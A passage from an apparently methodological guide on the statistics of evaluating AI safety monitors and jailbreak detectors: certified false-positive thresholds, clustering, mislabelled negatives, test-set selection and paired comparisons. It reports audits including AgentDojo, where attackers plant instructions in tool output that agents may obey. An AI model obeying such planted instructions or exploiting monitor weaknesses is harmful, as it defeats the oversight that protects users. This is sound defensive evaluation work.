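At the minimum size the detector can't flag any of the calibration negatives. Larger sets allow some. If the threshold is the r-th highest of n scores, it is too low when fewer than r of them exceed the ideal threshold, and the chance of that is

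sum over j from 0 to r − 1 of C(n, j) × budgetʲ × (1 − budget)ⁿ⁻ʲ

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j examples from n. The evaluator takes the largest r for which this sum is at most 5%. The calculation doesn't depend on the distribution of the scores, and ties only make the threshold more cautious, provided that the detector flags scores strictly above it.

Certification costs some detection, because the threshold has to leave a margin for bad luck. For a 1% budget at 95% confidence:

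| Calibration negatives | How many the detector may flag | Average true FPR | TPR of A at that FPR | TPR of B at that FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 0.33% | 14% | 49% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.50% | 19% | 52% |
| 10,000 | 83 | 0.84% | 28% | 57% |
| Unlimited | 1% | 1.00% | 31% | 58% |

The uncertified threshold would let the detector flag ten of the 1,000, and it would exceed the budget 58% of the time. Whether a guarantee is worth losing six points of B's detection rate depends on how strict the budget is, and a team that can read 10% more alarms than it planned for doesn't need one.

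Tong and colleagues also plot the certified FPR limits against intervals for the TPR, in plots called NP-ROC bands. In one simulation, they compared two scores. The positives averaged one unit higher than the negatives on both, but on the second score the positives were also much more spread out. The second score has the lower AUC, but according to the bands, it has the higher TPR when the FPR budget is below 5%.

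An evaluator with fewer negatives than the minimum can still set a threshold by making assumptions about how the data are distributed. Tong, Xia and colleagues (2018), in *Neyman-Pearson classification*, give the example of a lung cancer dataset with 31 patients in the class whose errors the user wants to limit, when a 5% limit requires 59. They derive a threshold that works with smaller samples by assuming that the features follow normal distributions with the same covariance in both classes. This assumption supplies the information about the tail that is missing from the data. For a language model's harmless traffic, it is as hard to defend as extrapolating a binormal curve, and collecting more harmless examples is usually easier.

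### How far can the realised FPR stray by chance?

Even when the calibration and test examples come from the same source, the realised FPR on a test set varies because the threshold is estimated from one sample and the FPR is measured on another. In Tehabsim and colleagues' tests, ten of about 1,000 calibration prompts scored above the threshold. The 500 test prompts should then contain between 1 and 12 false alarms about 97% of the time, which is a realised FPR of 0.2% to 2.4%.

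MTK raised ten false alarms on Vicuna at the 1% budget, a rate of 2.0%. Chance alone would produce a rate at least that high about 10% of the time, so this result doesn't indicate a problem. However, MTK's false positive rates of 12% to 27% with a threshold set for a 5% rate on Dolly are far higher than chance would produce.

By the same calculation, zero false alarms among 75 test negatives is compatible with a true FPR of nearly 5%, so even a result this good is weak evidence of a low FPR.

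### An audit with thresholds fixed in advance

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) applied certified thresholds to monitors in four settings, at 95% confidence and with budgets of 5% and 10%. In each setting, Gao compared a probe, a monitor that sees only text and other visible information, and a joint monitor that combines the two. Gao set the thresholds on calibration data and kept them fixed on the test set.

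| Setting | What the monitor predicts | What counts as one unit | Calibration negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure | Whether an input is high-stakes | One input | 69 |
| LASR | Whether Llama-3.2-3B will refuse | One request | 372 |
| AgentDojo | Whether an agent will obey instructions planted by an attacker | One case, attempted ten times | 100 |
| ST-WebAgentBench | Whether a browser agent's task will fail | One task template | 23 |

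Models Under Pressure is McKenzie and colleagues' high-stakes dataset. In AgentDojo, the attacker hides instructions in text that a tool returns to the agent, and the monitor scores the agent's state just before its next step. A case is a false positive if a safe attempt triggers an alarm and a detection if an unsafe attempt does, so a case with both kinds of attempt counts in both rates.

| Monitor | AUC | Realised FPR, 5% budget | TPR, 5% budget | Realised FPR, 10% budget | TPR, 10% budget |
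|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure, joint | 0.957 | 0.7% | 64.2% | 2.3% | 74.2% |
| LASR, joint | 0.935 | 2.4% | 71.9% | 9.1% | 78.2% |
| AgentDojo, joint | 0.799 | 0% | 2.6% | 20.0% | 57.9% |
| AgentDojo, probe on average activations | 0.922 (per attempt) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10.5% |
| ST-WebAgentBench, joint | 0.871 | no threshold | no threshold | no threshold | no threshold |

Gao set a target for the project beforehand, a TPR of 80% at both budgets, and no monitor met it. Gao doesn't present this target as a general standard. The monitors were still of some use. On Models Under Pressure at the 5% budget, the joint monitor's TPR was 26 percentage points higher than the text-only monitor's (95% interval 15 to 43), and on LASR it was 11 points higher (8 to 14).

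Gao distinguishes three reasons why a monitor with a good AUC can fail at its threshold. There may be too few negatives to certify a threshold. The positives may not stand out from the highest-scoring negatives, so no acceptable threshold catches many positives. The threshold may not transfer, because the calibration negatives differ from those the monitor scores later. More calibration data addresses the shortage of negatives, but it doesn't make the detector better at separating positives from negatives, and it helps with transfer only if the new data resemble deployment traffic more closely than the old data.

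### Too few negatives

ST-WebAgentBench is the clearest case. It has only 23 calibration negatives, but a 10% FPR budget requires 29 and a 5% budget requires 59, so the procedure set no threshold and the monitors raised no alarms. Gao records this as abstention, because reporting an FPR of zero would make a lack of data look like a success. The required confidence level is partly a matter of convention. Setting the threshold at the highest of the 23 scores would have kept the FPR within 10% with 91% confidence, which some operators might accept, but within 5% with only 69% confidence.

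Too few negatives in the calibration set probably also explain much of the result on Models Under Pressure. The 69 negatives are enough to certify a 5% FPR budget, but only with the threshold at the highest score among them. At that threshold, the joint monitor's realised FPR was 0.7%, about a seventh of the budget. At the looser threshold for the 10% budget, the same monitor caught 74.2% of positives at a realised FPR of 2.3%, so its TPR at a true 5% FPR on that test set is at least 74%. The 64% TPR reported for the 5% budget, beside an AUC of 0.957, therefore reflects the size of the calibration set as much as the monitor's performance.

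### Poor separation in the tail

LASR had 372 calibration negatives, and the margin reduced TPR less there. Gao also tried uncertified thresholds, which omit the margin. At the 5% budget, this raised the probe's TPR only from 71.9% to 74.8%, so the main limit was the overlap in scores between requests the model refused and the highest-scoring ones it answered. Moving more of the data into calibration did not help either. At the 10% budget, the uncertified threshold raised the probe's TPR to 81.3%, above the 80% requirement, but the realised FPR was 11.4%.

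In the published LASR split, 207 of the 969 test requests also occur in the training data, which could have inflated these results. On the other 762 requests, the joint monitor caught 70.7% and 77.4% at the two budgets, slightly less than on the full test set.

Separation was far worse on AgentDojo at the 5% budget. The probe on average activations had an AUC of 0.922 but caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt. These two numbers are not directly comparable, because the AUC is computed over single attempts, while the detection count concerns whole cases, in which the highest-scoring of several safe attempts sets the score to beat. For a probe on the last token, Gao reports an AUC over cases of 0.803, and that probe caught two of the 38. Zero detections in 38 cases is compatible with a true detection rate of up to 9%, which would still be poor.

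AgentDojo also shows how unstable such figures are. Gao reanalysed the attempts one at a time, with a new threshold for each of the ten random seeds. At the 10% budget, the text-only monitor's TPR ranged from 5% to 94% across seeds. Each seed had few positives for measuring the TPR and few negatives for setting the threshold, and a researcher who ran only one seed could not have known whether its TPR was unusually high or low.

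### A threshold that does not transfer

At AgentDojo's 10% budget, the detectors raised too many false alarms. The last-token probe raised them in 14 of 75 cases (18.7%), and the text-only and joint monitors each did so in 15 (20.0%). The probe's threshold was the fifth-highest of 100 calibration scores. If the calibration and test cases came from the same distribution, the expected number of false alarms would be about four, and the probability of 14 or more would be about 0.2%, after allowing for chance in both samples.

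The calibration and test cases used the same benchmark, agent and monitor but different user tasks, and the difference in tasks was apparently enough to change the results. The false alarms were also unevenly spread. At the 5% budget, the text-only monitor had an overall FPR of 2.7%, but both of its false alarms came from tasks in Slack, the workplace messaging app, where its FPR was 14.3%. A certified threshold limits the average FPR over all traffic like the calibration set. It does not guarantee that limit for any one kind of task or for future traffic, which may differ from the calibration set.

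Before the test, Gao set a minimum of 40 positive cases. The test had only 38, and Gao labelled the AgentDojo results as insufficiently supported instead of running more. The shortfall matters much more for the true positive rates, which are calculated from the positive cases, than for the false positive rates.

### Training for the threshold

Developers can also train a monitor for the false positive rates at which it will run. Gao tried this on LASR, with a probe trained to maximise the partial AUC between 0 and 10% FPR. The new probe had a lower overall AUC than the original (0.918 versus 0.934), but at the 10% FPR budget its TPR was higher (81.1% versus 77.8%) and its realised FPR was lower (6.7% versus 8.7%). Because the realised FPR was lower, a looser threshold can't explain the higher TPR. Choosing between the probes by AUC would have meant picking the worse one at this budget.

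The gain is about 16 of the roughly 490 requests that the model refused, and Gao had seen results on this test set before trying the new objective. A version aimed at the 5% budget, with its design fixed separately, caught only 57.4%, compared with 71.9% for the ordinary probe. Gao presents the experiment as a diagnostic and doesn't recommend the objective.

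## When do the examples carry less information than their number suggests?

The intervals in the last two sections treat every example as independent, but safety test sets often contain groups of related examples. An evaluator who needs 200 jailbreaks may write 20 templates and put ten harmful requests into each, or have a language model paraphrase 20 requests ten times. Someone testing a deception probe may sample ten answers from each of 20 scenarios. If the detector misses one prompt from a template, it will probably miss most of the others, so ten prompts from one template carry less information than ten unrelated ones. The 500 SAA prompts in Tehabsim and colleagues' tests all make the same underlying request.

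### Effective sample size

Suppose a test set has n examples in clusters of k, and r is the correlation between the results for two examples from the same cluster. The number of independent examples that would give the same precision is

effective sample size = n ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

For 200 attacks in 20 clusters of ten, with a within-cluster correlation of 0.5, the effective sample size is 200 ÷ 5.5, or about 36. If the detector catches 80% of the attacks, an evaluator who assumes independence will calculate a standard error of 2.8 percentage points and a 95% interval of 74% to 86%. The correct standard error is 6.6 points, which gives an interval of 67% to 93%.

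Writing more variants of the same templates barely increases the effective sample size. Going from 10 to 100 variants of each of the 20 templates increases the number of prompts from 200 to 2,000, but the effective sample size only rises from 36 to 40. Spreading the original 200 prompts over 40 templates raises it to 67.

The correlation depends on what the examples share. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured it on two benchmarks for language models. Variants of the same mathematics template had a correlation of about 0.74. The standard deviation of the model's score between draws was 2.7 points when Qiu drew 100 problems from 100 templates, and 9.2 points with ten variants of each of ten templates. Programming tasks from the same code repository had a correlation of only about 0.04, so 40 tasks from two repositories still gave about as much information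 as 26 tasks chosen at random. Jailbreaks from one template are probably closer to the mathematics problems, but I know of no published estimate for safety detectors.

### Clustered standard errors

An evaluator who has the results doesn't need to guess r. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends a clustered standard error, a method from the social sciences that estimates the dependence from the data. Let sᵢ be 1 if the detector flags example i and 0 if it doesn't, and let s̄ be the average. Then

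clustered variance = ordinary variance + (1 ÷ n²) × sum of (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

where the sum covers every ordered pair of different examples in the same cluster. If examples in a cluster tend to succeed or fail together, most of the products are positive and the variance grows. If they are unrelated, the products roughly cancel.

Miller, a researcher at Anthropic, calculated both standard errors for Anthropic models on three question sets. The last column below follows from the ratio.

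| Question set | Questions | Clusters | Clustered ÷ ordinary standard error | Equivalent independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (questions about passages) | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | about 1,000 |
| MGSM (mathematics problems, each in ten languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | about 700 |
| RACE-H (questions about passages) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | about 2,900 |

DROP has nearly three times as many questions as RACE-H but gives a less precise average. The formula applies to a detector's TPR or FPR at a threshold fixed in advance, because each is an average of ones and zeros. Miller also warns against treating several answers to one question as independent. This warning applies to an evaluator who samples ten answers from each scenario and counts them as ten observations.

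### What clustering does to an AUC

In *Nonparametric bootstrap methods for interval estimation*, Pang, Ju and colleagues (2023) simulated a blood test for pigs, with six samples from each of 100 animals. In one design, 40 animals supplied only negatives, and the other 60 each supplied one negative and five positives. In a second design, each animal's samples were either all negative or all positive. For each setting, they generated 2,000 datasets and counted how often a 95% bootstrap interval contained the true AUC, which was 0.91.

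| Correlation within an animal | Ordinary bootstrap, some animals in both classes | Ordinary bootstrap, each animal in one class | Cluster bootstrap, either design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 94% | 94% | 94% |
| 0.45 | 82% | 75% | 94% |
| 0.98 | 63% | 55% | 94% |

The ordinary bootstrap resamples single observations, so it treats one animal's six samples as independent. The cluster bootstrap draws whole animals with replacement and keeps all the samples from each one. At the highest correlation, its intervals were more than twice as wide as the ordinary bootstrap's. Pang and colleagues also tried resampling within each animal after drawing the animals. That gave coverage of 94% to 99%, but the intervals were wider than necessary when the correlation was low.

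Clustering reduces the information in the examples much less when each cluster contains a random mix of positives and negatives. Bay, Glynn and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Risk Prediction with Hierarchical Data*, simulated eyes within people within families, and randomly labelled each eye positive or negative. Two eyes of the same person had a correlation of 0.8, yet DeLong's interval, which ignores the clusters, still had average coverage of about 94%. In a cluster where all the scores are high, the positives outscore more negatives than usual, but the negatives also outscore more positives, and the two effects partly cancel.

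A deception test benefits from this cancellation if it pairs an honest and a deceptive answer to the same scenario. Jailbreak tests usually lack this pairing, because each template produces only attacks and the harmless prompts come from elsewhere. They resemble the design in which each animal belongs to one class, where ignoring the clusters caused the largest errors.

The statistician Nancy Obuchowski extended DeLong's method to clustered data in 1997. Each example still gets the share of the opposite class that it ranks correctly against. But instead of squaring each share's difference from the AUC, her method first adds up the differences within a cluster. If Pᶜ is the total for the positives in cluster c and Nᶜ the total for its negatives, then, apart from small corrections for the number of clusters,

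variance = sum over clusters of (Pᶜ ÷ m + Nᶜ ÷ n)²

where m and n are again the numbers of positives and negatives. A cluster in which high scores help the positives and hurt the negatives has totals of opposite sign, which reduces the variance.

In the first section, Detector 2's four positives outscored 1, 1, 4/6 and 2/6 of the negatives, for an AUC of 0.75. Suppose the first two positives came from one template and the other two from another. Their deviations from 0.75 sum to 0.5 for the first template and −0.5 for the second, so the positives contribute (0.5² + 0.5²) ÷ 4² = 0.031 to the variance of the AUC. The correction for having only two clusters doubles this to 0.063, compared with 0.025 when the four positives counted as independent. The standard error of the AUC rises from 0.18 to 0.27.

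The guide *ROC analysis of clustered data with R* applies the method to Obuchowski's example, in which a radiologist assessed 65 arteries in 36 patients. The AUC was 0.984, with a standard error of 0.011, and the software gave an interval from 0.963 to 1.005. Even with the clustered standard error, the interval can extend above 1, so the conversion to the logit scale is still necessary, and here it gives 0.94 to 0.996.

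### When there are too few clusters

Both remedies estimate the variation between clusters from the clusters in the test set, so they work poorly when there are few clusters. In Qiu's tests with 100 mathematics problems, a bootstrap over templates had 97% coverage with 50 templates, 93% with 20 and 85% with ten. With ten templates, ignoring them reduced coverage to 51%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova also found in simulations that clustered standard errors give intervals with the wrong coverage on small sets (*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, 2025). They recommend a Bayesian model that includes the clusters.

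Qiu's alternative is to estimate r from earlier data with more clusters, then multiply the ordinary standard error by √(1 + (k − 1) × r). This brought coverage of the model's average score to between 93% and 98% on the concentrated sets. An evaluator with only ten jailbreak templates could estimate r from an older, larger test set, provided that prompts from the same template are about as closely related in both sets.

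Clustered negatives also make certified thresholds less reliable. The rule that 299 harmless prompts can certify a 1% budget assumes that the prompts are independent. Suppose an evaluator uses 300 prompts from 30 templates, and prompts from the same template always get the same score. If the evaluator sets the threshold at the highest calibration score, the probability that it is too low to meet the budget is 0.99³⁰, or 74%, but the evaluator believes it is 5%.

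### Which population does the interval describe?

Miller treats the questions in an evaluation as a random draw from an unlimited "super-population" of questions. A confidence interval applies to that population, which for a safety test is often narrower than the population the operator has in mind.

At the 5% budget on Llama-2, MTK caught an average of 57% of prompts across Tehabsim and colleagues' twelve families. If we treat the families as fixed and the prompts within them as independent, the standard error is about 1.5 points and the interval is 54% to 60%, before allowing for uncertainty in the threshold. This interval applies only to further prompts from the same twelve families.

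For a claim about jailbreak families in general, the sample size is the number of families, which is only twelve. Their detection rates run from 3% to 96%, with a standard deviation of 31 points. The standard error of the average is therefore 8.9 points. A 95% interval for the average, based on the t distribution, runs from 37% to 77%, and the rate for any single new family could fall almost anywhere from 0% to 100%.

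Even the wider interval is valid only if new families resemble a random draw from the same source as the old ones. Three of the twelve families are persuasive rewrites produced by different language models, so arguably fewer than twelve are independent. Attackers also look for methods that work, which makes future attacks a biased sample. Tehabsim and colleagues acknowledge that their bootstrap intervals don't measure generalisation to unseen jailbreak strategies.

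Training and reference data raise the same issue. MTK's detection rate for SAA on Mistral ranged from 0 to 100% across reference sets, on the same test prompts. The rate was 100% with the released seed, but the median over 50 seeds was 30%. Resampling the test prompts could not have revealed this variation.

| Claim | What to resample or repeat |
|---|---|
| This detector catches new prompts of the same kinds | Templates, requests or scenarios |
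| This detector catches new kinds of attack | Attack families |
| This training method produces good detectors | Training runs, with new seeds and new training data |
| This reference-based method works | Reference sets |

For the last two claims, the evaluator has to rebuild the detector and reset its threshold for each run, then count each run as one observation. With five runs, a 95% interval for the average extends 1.24 standard deviations on either side, so five runs are enough to reveal large instability but not to measure the average closely. If the claim covers both new runs and new prompts, each bootstrap resample should draw runs and prompt clusters separately and score the drawn runs on the drawn clusters. Radiologists have a similar problem when several people read the same scans. The methods in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* treat both readers and cases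 as samples, so the conclusions apply to other readers and patients.

### A few wrong labels at the top of the ranking

More examples reduce sampling error, but they don't correct wrong labels. With 1,000 negatives, a 1% FPR limit allows ten false positives. Ten harmful prompts mislabelled as harmless take up all ten if the detector correctly scores them above every truly harmless prompt. The threshold then has to sit at the score of the highest-scoring truly harmless prompt, where the real FPR is about 0.1%. Detector B's measured TPR would fall from 58% to about 40%, and detector A's from 31% to about 5%, while B's AUC would fall only from 0.915 to about 0.908.

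Measured TPR falls quickly once the share of mislabelled negatives exceeds the false-positive budget. If 2% of the negatives are really attacks that score like any other attack, then at a 1% budget even a perfect detector's threshold falls near the median attack score. Its measured TPR is therefore about 50%, although its measured AUC is still 0.99. At a 0.1% budget, its measured TPR would be about 5%. Measuring TPR reliably at 0.1% FPR therefore requires negatives with fewer than one hidden attack in 1,000, and few collections of real conversations are certain to meet that standard.

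How often this happens depends on how people made the labels. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents a classifier for harmful text, re-examines 1,420 of the classifier's apparent errors on an English-language benchmark. The developers judged that 77% of the apparent misses were harmless texts labelled as harmful, but only 3% of the apparent false alarms were harmful texts labelled as harmless. *GLiGuard* (2026) describes similar misses on a moderation dataset, where people's accounts of their own injuries are labelled "unsafe". Harmless texts labelled as harmful lower the measured TPR without moving the threshold. The 3% figure is reassuring about that benchmark's negatives, though it relies on the developers' own judgements and covers false alarms at the classifier's usual threshold, not only those with the highest scores. It also gives little reassurance about negatives that nobody has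 labelled by hand.

Correcting labels only where the detector appears to be wrong biases the evaluation in its favor. Each correction can only improve its results, while wrong labels that agree with it stay in place. Reviewers should also check a sample of its apparent successes, without seeing its scores.

### Choosing the best version on the test set

Researchers usually try several versions of a detector, such as a probe on each layer of a model or a monitor with different prompts. If they choose the version with the best test result and report that same result, it will overstate the detector's performance on average, because that version probably scored best partly by chance.

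Suppose probes on 30 layers all have a true AUC of 0.90, and the test set has about 50 examples of each class, so each measured AUC has a standard error of 0.03. If the errors were independent, the highest measured AUC would average about 0.96. Probes tested on the same examples have correlated errors, and with a correlation of 0.8 the highest would average about 0.93. The overestimate is larger for TPR at 1% FPR because its standard error is larger. If 30 versions as good as detector B were tested on 100 positives and 200 negatives with the same correlation, the highest measured TPR would be about 7 points too high on average. An ordinary confidence interval around the best result doesn't correct for choosing it from many.

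Seeds can be selected in the same way. Like the Llama-3 seed, the seeds released with MTK for Mistral and Vicuna had the highest average AUC out of about 50 seeds, and the one for Llama-2 ranked second. If someone had picked the four seeds at random, the chance that all four would rank first or second would be about one in 400,000. Tehabsim and colleagues draw no conclusion about how the developers chose the seeds, but the released results clearly don't represent a typical seed.

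The simplest remedy is to choose the layer, prompt and seed on a separate selection set, then run the chosen detector once on the test set. Tehabsim and colleagues chose the layer for their own linear probe by cross-validation on the reference prompts, without using the test attacks. The threshold also needs to be chosen on separate data. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (2026), which audits safety benchmarks for models that process images, chooses a threshold on one half of its groups of related examples and scores it on the other half. It draws new halves in every bootstrap resample, so the interval also reflects variation in the choice of threshold.

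When there are too few examples for a separate selection set, nested resampling can replace it:

1. Divide the clusters into, say, five parts and set one part aside.
2. Use cross-validation within the other four parts to choose the layer, prompt or other settings.
3. Train the chosen version on those four parts and test it on the part set aside.
4. Repeat until each part has served as the test part, then average the results.

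Different rounds may choose different layers, so the average estimates how well the whole procedure works, including how it chooses a layer, rather than how well any one detector works.

In either method, all the examples from one source have to stay on the same side of a split. Qiu first divided mathematics templates at random within each difficulty level, then found that nearly all the original questions in one part also appeared in the other at a different level. Fixing the split hardly changed the results, but the risk is greater when a classifier can learn to recognise the source. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tests classifiers for malicious prompts on 18 datasets, six of them entirely malicious and five entirely harmless. On those eleven, a classifier can infer the label from the dataset's style, which improves its score under a random split. The study therefore also tests classifiers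 on datasets left out of training. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) cites research in which the AUC was several points higher with ordinary splits than when whole datasets were left out.

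## How should two detectors be compared on the same examples?

Two detectors' catch rates can differ significantly even when their 95% intervals overlap. Suppose one detector catches 60 of 100 attacks and another catches 45, each at a threshold fixed in advance. Their intervals are about 50% to 70% and 35% to 55%. The interval for the difference of 15 percentage points runs from 1 to 29 points, which excludes zero. This calculation assumes the detectors scored two separate samples of attacks. If they scored the same 100 attacks, the interval for the difference is probably narrower.

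### Why overlapping intervals mislead

Two independent errors are unlikely both to be large and to push the difference the same way, so the standard error of a difference is less than the sum of the two standard errors:

SE of the difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

In the example, each rate has a standard error of about 0.05. The standard error of their difference is 0.07, but checking whether the intervals overlap treats it as 0.10. Nicholls (2016) discusses the same problem for programs that rank molecules as possible drugs in *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 2*. Most scientists he polled informally thought, wrongly, that two slightly overlapping 95% intervals meant no significant difference. For independent samples with similar standard errors, 84% intervals are a better visual check. In the simulations in *Contrasting Diversity Values*, overlap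 between 84% intervals best matched a test at the 5% level.

Nicholls shows that separate 95% intervals, if symmetric, are enough to judge whether two detectors differ significantly in two cases. If the intervals don't overlap, the difference is significant. If one lies entirely inside the other, the difference is not significant, however closely the two detectors' errors are related. If they only partly overlap, the comparison requires an interval for the difference itself.

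### What pairing adds

Two detectors tested on the same attacks tend to find the same ones hard. If the sample happens to contain many subtle attacks, both rates fall, and the difference between them changes less than either rate. The variance of the difference therefore has a third term:

variance of the difference = SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 × r × SE₁ × SE₂

where r is the correlation between the two detectors' results. The last part, r × SE₁ × SE₂, is their covariance. Suppose both detectors catch 40 of the 100 attacks, the first alone catches 20 more, and the second alone catches 5 more. The correlation is then 0.53, the standard error of the difference falls from 0.070 to 0.048, and the interval narrows to between 6 and 24 points.

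Miller calls this reduction in variance "free", and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) likewise recommends paired comparisons as a general practice. With equal standard errors and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance, which is worth as much as doubling the test set. (Miller's own example with these values says the variance falls by a third, but his formula gives a half.)

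Pairing doesn't remove randomness in a detector's own output. A prompted monitor may flag an attack on one run and miss it on the next, and this variation is independent of a second monitor's variation on the same attack. Running each monitor several times per example reduces this noise. In one of Miller's calculations, with 198 questions, increasing the number of answers per question from one to ten reduces the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5. If a monitor will run once per request, the evaluator should average its flags rather than its scores, because averaging the scores would create a different and probably better detector.

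### DeLong's paired test for AUCs

*Comparing the areas under two or more correlated receiver operating characteristic curves* (DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson, 1988) presents a method designed for comparing tests on the same patients. To compare two detectors, the evaluator calculates each example's share of correctly ranked pairs under both, subtracts one detector's shares from the other's, and continues as for a single AUC. Working with these differences automatically accounts for the covariance between the two AUCs.

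We can illustrate the arithmetic with Detectors 1 and 2, which have four positives and six negatives, if both score lists have the examples in the same order.

| | Four positives | Six negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Detector 1's shares | 5/6, 5/6, 5/6, 4/6 | 0, 3/4, 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Detector 2's shares | 1, 1, 4/6, 2/6 | 2/4, 2/4, 3/4, 3/4, 1, 1 |
| Difference | −1/6, −1/6, 1/6, 2/6 | −2/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 0, 0 |
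| Variance of the differences | 0.063 | 0.085 |

The variance of the AUC difference is 0.063/4 + 0.085/6 = 0.030, so the standard error is 0.17. Adding the two detectors' separate variances would have given a standard error of 0.25. Either way, Detector 1's lead of 0.04 on ten examples is far too small to show that it is better.

The correlation can be much higher when two detectors rely on related signals. *Nonparametric Simultaneous Confidence Intervals for Multiple Comparisons of Correlated Areas* (Yue, 2011) uses two blood protein measurements to predict whether surgery succeeded in 20 cancer patients. The AUCs are 0.39 and 0.48. Yue's figures imply that the standard error of the difference would be 0.22 if the two measurements were independent, but is only 0.08 with the covariance included. Hanley and McNeil made a similar correction in *A method of comparing the areas under receiver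 operating characteristic curves* (1983), which found the correlation from a table that assumed normal distributions.

DeLong's interval for a difference is symmetric, which causes the same trouble on small sets as it does for a single high AUC. Yue instead starts from each AUC's logit interval. Let the first AUC lie a distance l₁ above the lower end of its interval, and the second a distance u₂ below the upper end of its own. The lower end of the interval for the difference is then

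(AUC₁ − AUC₂) − √(l₁² + u₂² − 2 × r × l₁ × u₂)

and the upper end uses the other two distances in the same way.

### A paired bootstrap for the TPR at a fixed FPR

Each detector has its own threshold, and both thresholds depend on the same sample of negatives. A bootstrap can account for all of this if it keeps the two detectors' scores for each example together:

1. Draw positives at random from the original positives, with repeats, until there are as many as before. Do the same for the negatives. If the examples come in clusters, draw whole clusters.
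2. Set each detector's threshold again on the resampled negatives, so that the budgeted share of them scores above it.
3. Calculate both TPRs on the resampled positives.
4. Record the difference between the two TPRs.
5. Repeat a few thousand times. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the recorded differences are the ends of the 95% interval.

Resampling each detector's results separately would discard the pairing, and skipping the second step would leave out the error in the thresholds. Robin and colleagues' software runs this kind of test with 2,000 resamples by default. They consider that enough for one significant digit and suggest 10,000 for two. However, more resamples don't make up for having too few negatives above the threshold, which is also true when estimating a single TPR.

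*CivicBench* (2026) uses paired intervals of this general kind to compare detectors of AI-generated political video. When it tests detectors on clips altered to evade them, it resamples by the prompt that produced the clips. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) likewise resamples whole questions instead of single paraphrases. It also includes a check that would suit detectors, which compares two samples from the same model to see whether the procedure reports a difference when the true difference is zero.

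### When the thresholds stay fixed

If an operator has already set both detectors' thresholds on a separate calibration set and wants to know which detector to run, the thresholds should stay fixed during the comparison. Each attack in the test set has one of four outcomes: both detectors flag it, neither does, only the first does, or only the second does. McNemar's test, which *C2-Faith* (2026) uses to compare language models acting as judges, uses only the attacks that one detector flags and the other misses. If the detectors are equally good, each of these attacks is equally likely to have been flagged by either one.

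In the opening example, the first detector alone catches 20 attacks and the second alone catches 5. The chance of a split at least that uneven in 25 coin tosses is 0.4%, so the difference is significant. With fewer disagreements, the result is often inconclusive. *Case-Level Verification in Scanner-LLM Cascades* (2026) compares two ways of having a language model check a scanner's alerts. The new method was right in 13 of the 20 cases where the two disagreed (p = 0.26). The paper calls the direction favourable but claims no significant improvement. It also estimates that measuring a ten-point improvement in filtering false alarms would take about 200 false alarms, and it had 21.

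McNemar's test on the attacks doesn't measure false alarms, so a detector can do better on it simply because its threshold is lower. The realised FPRs therefore need comparing too, by applying the same test to the negatives. In Tehabsim and colleagues' tests on Vicuna, for example, MTK raised ten false alarms and HiddenDetect raised three on the same 500 harmless prompts. The p-value is 0.09 if no prompt set off both detectors, but 0.016 if MTK also flagged all three of the prompts that HiddenDetect did. The totals alone don't show whether the FPRs differ significantly, and a p-value of 0.09 wouldn't show that they are equal.

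If one detector has a higher TPR and a lower FPR, there is no conflict. If it is higher on both, the operator has to decide whether the extra detections are worth the extra false alarms, or use more data to reset the thresholds to the same FPR. McNemar's test also assumes independent examples, and attacks written from the same template may not be independent. For those, Miller's clustered standard error can be applied to the paired differences just as it is to a single detector's results.

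### Detectors A and B with 100 attacks

Detector A has the higher AUC, and detector B catches more at 1% FPR. The table shows how large a test set would be needed to show this. Its calculations use the measured values as the true ones and leave out any gain from pairing. Each interval is for the leading detector's advantage.

| | Difference | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| **100 positives, 1,000 negatives** | | | |
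| AUC | 0.037 in favour of A | 0.025 | −0.01 to 0.09 |
| TPR at 1% FPR | 0.27 in favour of B | 0.10 | 0.08 to 0.46 |
| **100 positives, 200 negatives** | | | |
| AUC | 0.037 in favour of A | 0.025 | −0.01 to 0.09 |
| TPR at 1% FPR | 0.27 in favour of B | 0.17 | −0.06 to 0.60 |

With 1,000 negatives, the test shows that B catches more at 1% FPR, but not that A has the higher AUC. The standard error is much smaller for the AUC difference than for the difference in catch rate, but the AUC difference is smaller by an even larger factor. The 0.025 comes from the Hanley-McNeil shortcut and is approximate here. Calculating it from the normal distributions that define A and B gives about 0.020, and the interval still just includes zero.

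Two hundred negatives are too few to decide either comparison. An operator with a 1% budget might then fall back on AUC and choose A, the worse detector at that budget.

Pairing would help somewhat. Nicholls gives a formula for the difference between two TPRs at the same FPR:

variance = [V₁ + V₂ − 2 × C] ÷ m + [(s₁² + s₂²) × b(1 − b) − 2 × s₁ × s₂ × D] ÷ n

m and n are the numbers of positives and negatives, b is the FPR, s₁ and s₂ are the slopes of the two ROC curves at that FPR, and each V is TPR × (1 − TPR). C is the share of positives that both detectors flag, minus the product of the two TPRs. D is the share of negatives that both flag, minus b². Suppose B catches 25 of the 31 attacks that A catches, and half of each detector's false alarms are shared with the other. The standard error then falls from 0.10 to 0.08 with 1,000 negatives, and from 0.17 to 0.13 with 200. With 200 negatives,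 the interval would barely exclude zero, which is weak support for a decision when only two negatives set each threshold.

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) studies whether detector rankings change between familiar and altered test conditions. It counts a *reversal* only if one detector's lead in the first test and the other's lead in the second are both distinguishable from zero. The test with 1,000 negatives would justify choosing B at a 1% budget, but by that standard it would not establish that AUC and TPR disagree.

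### Testing partial areas and whole curves

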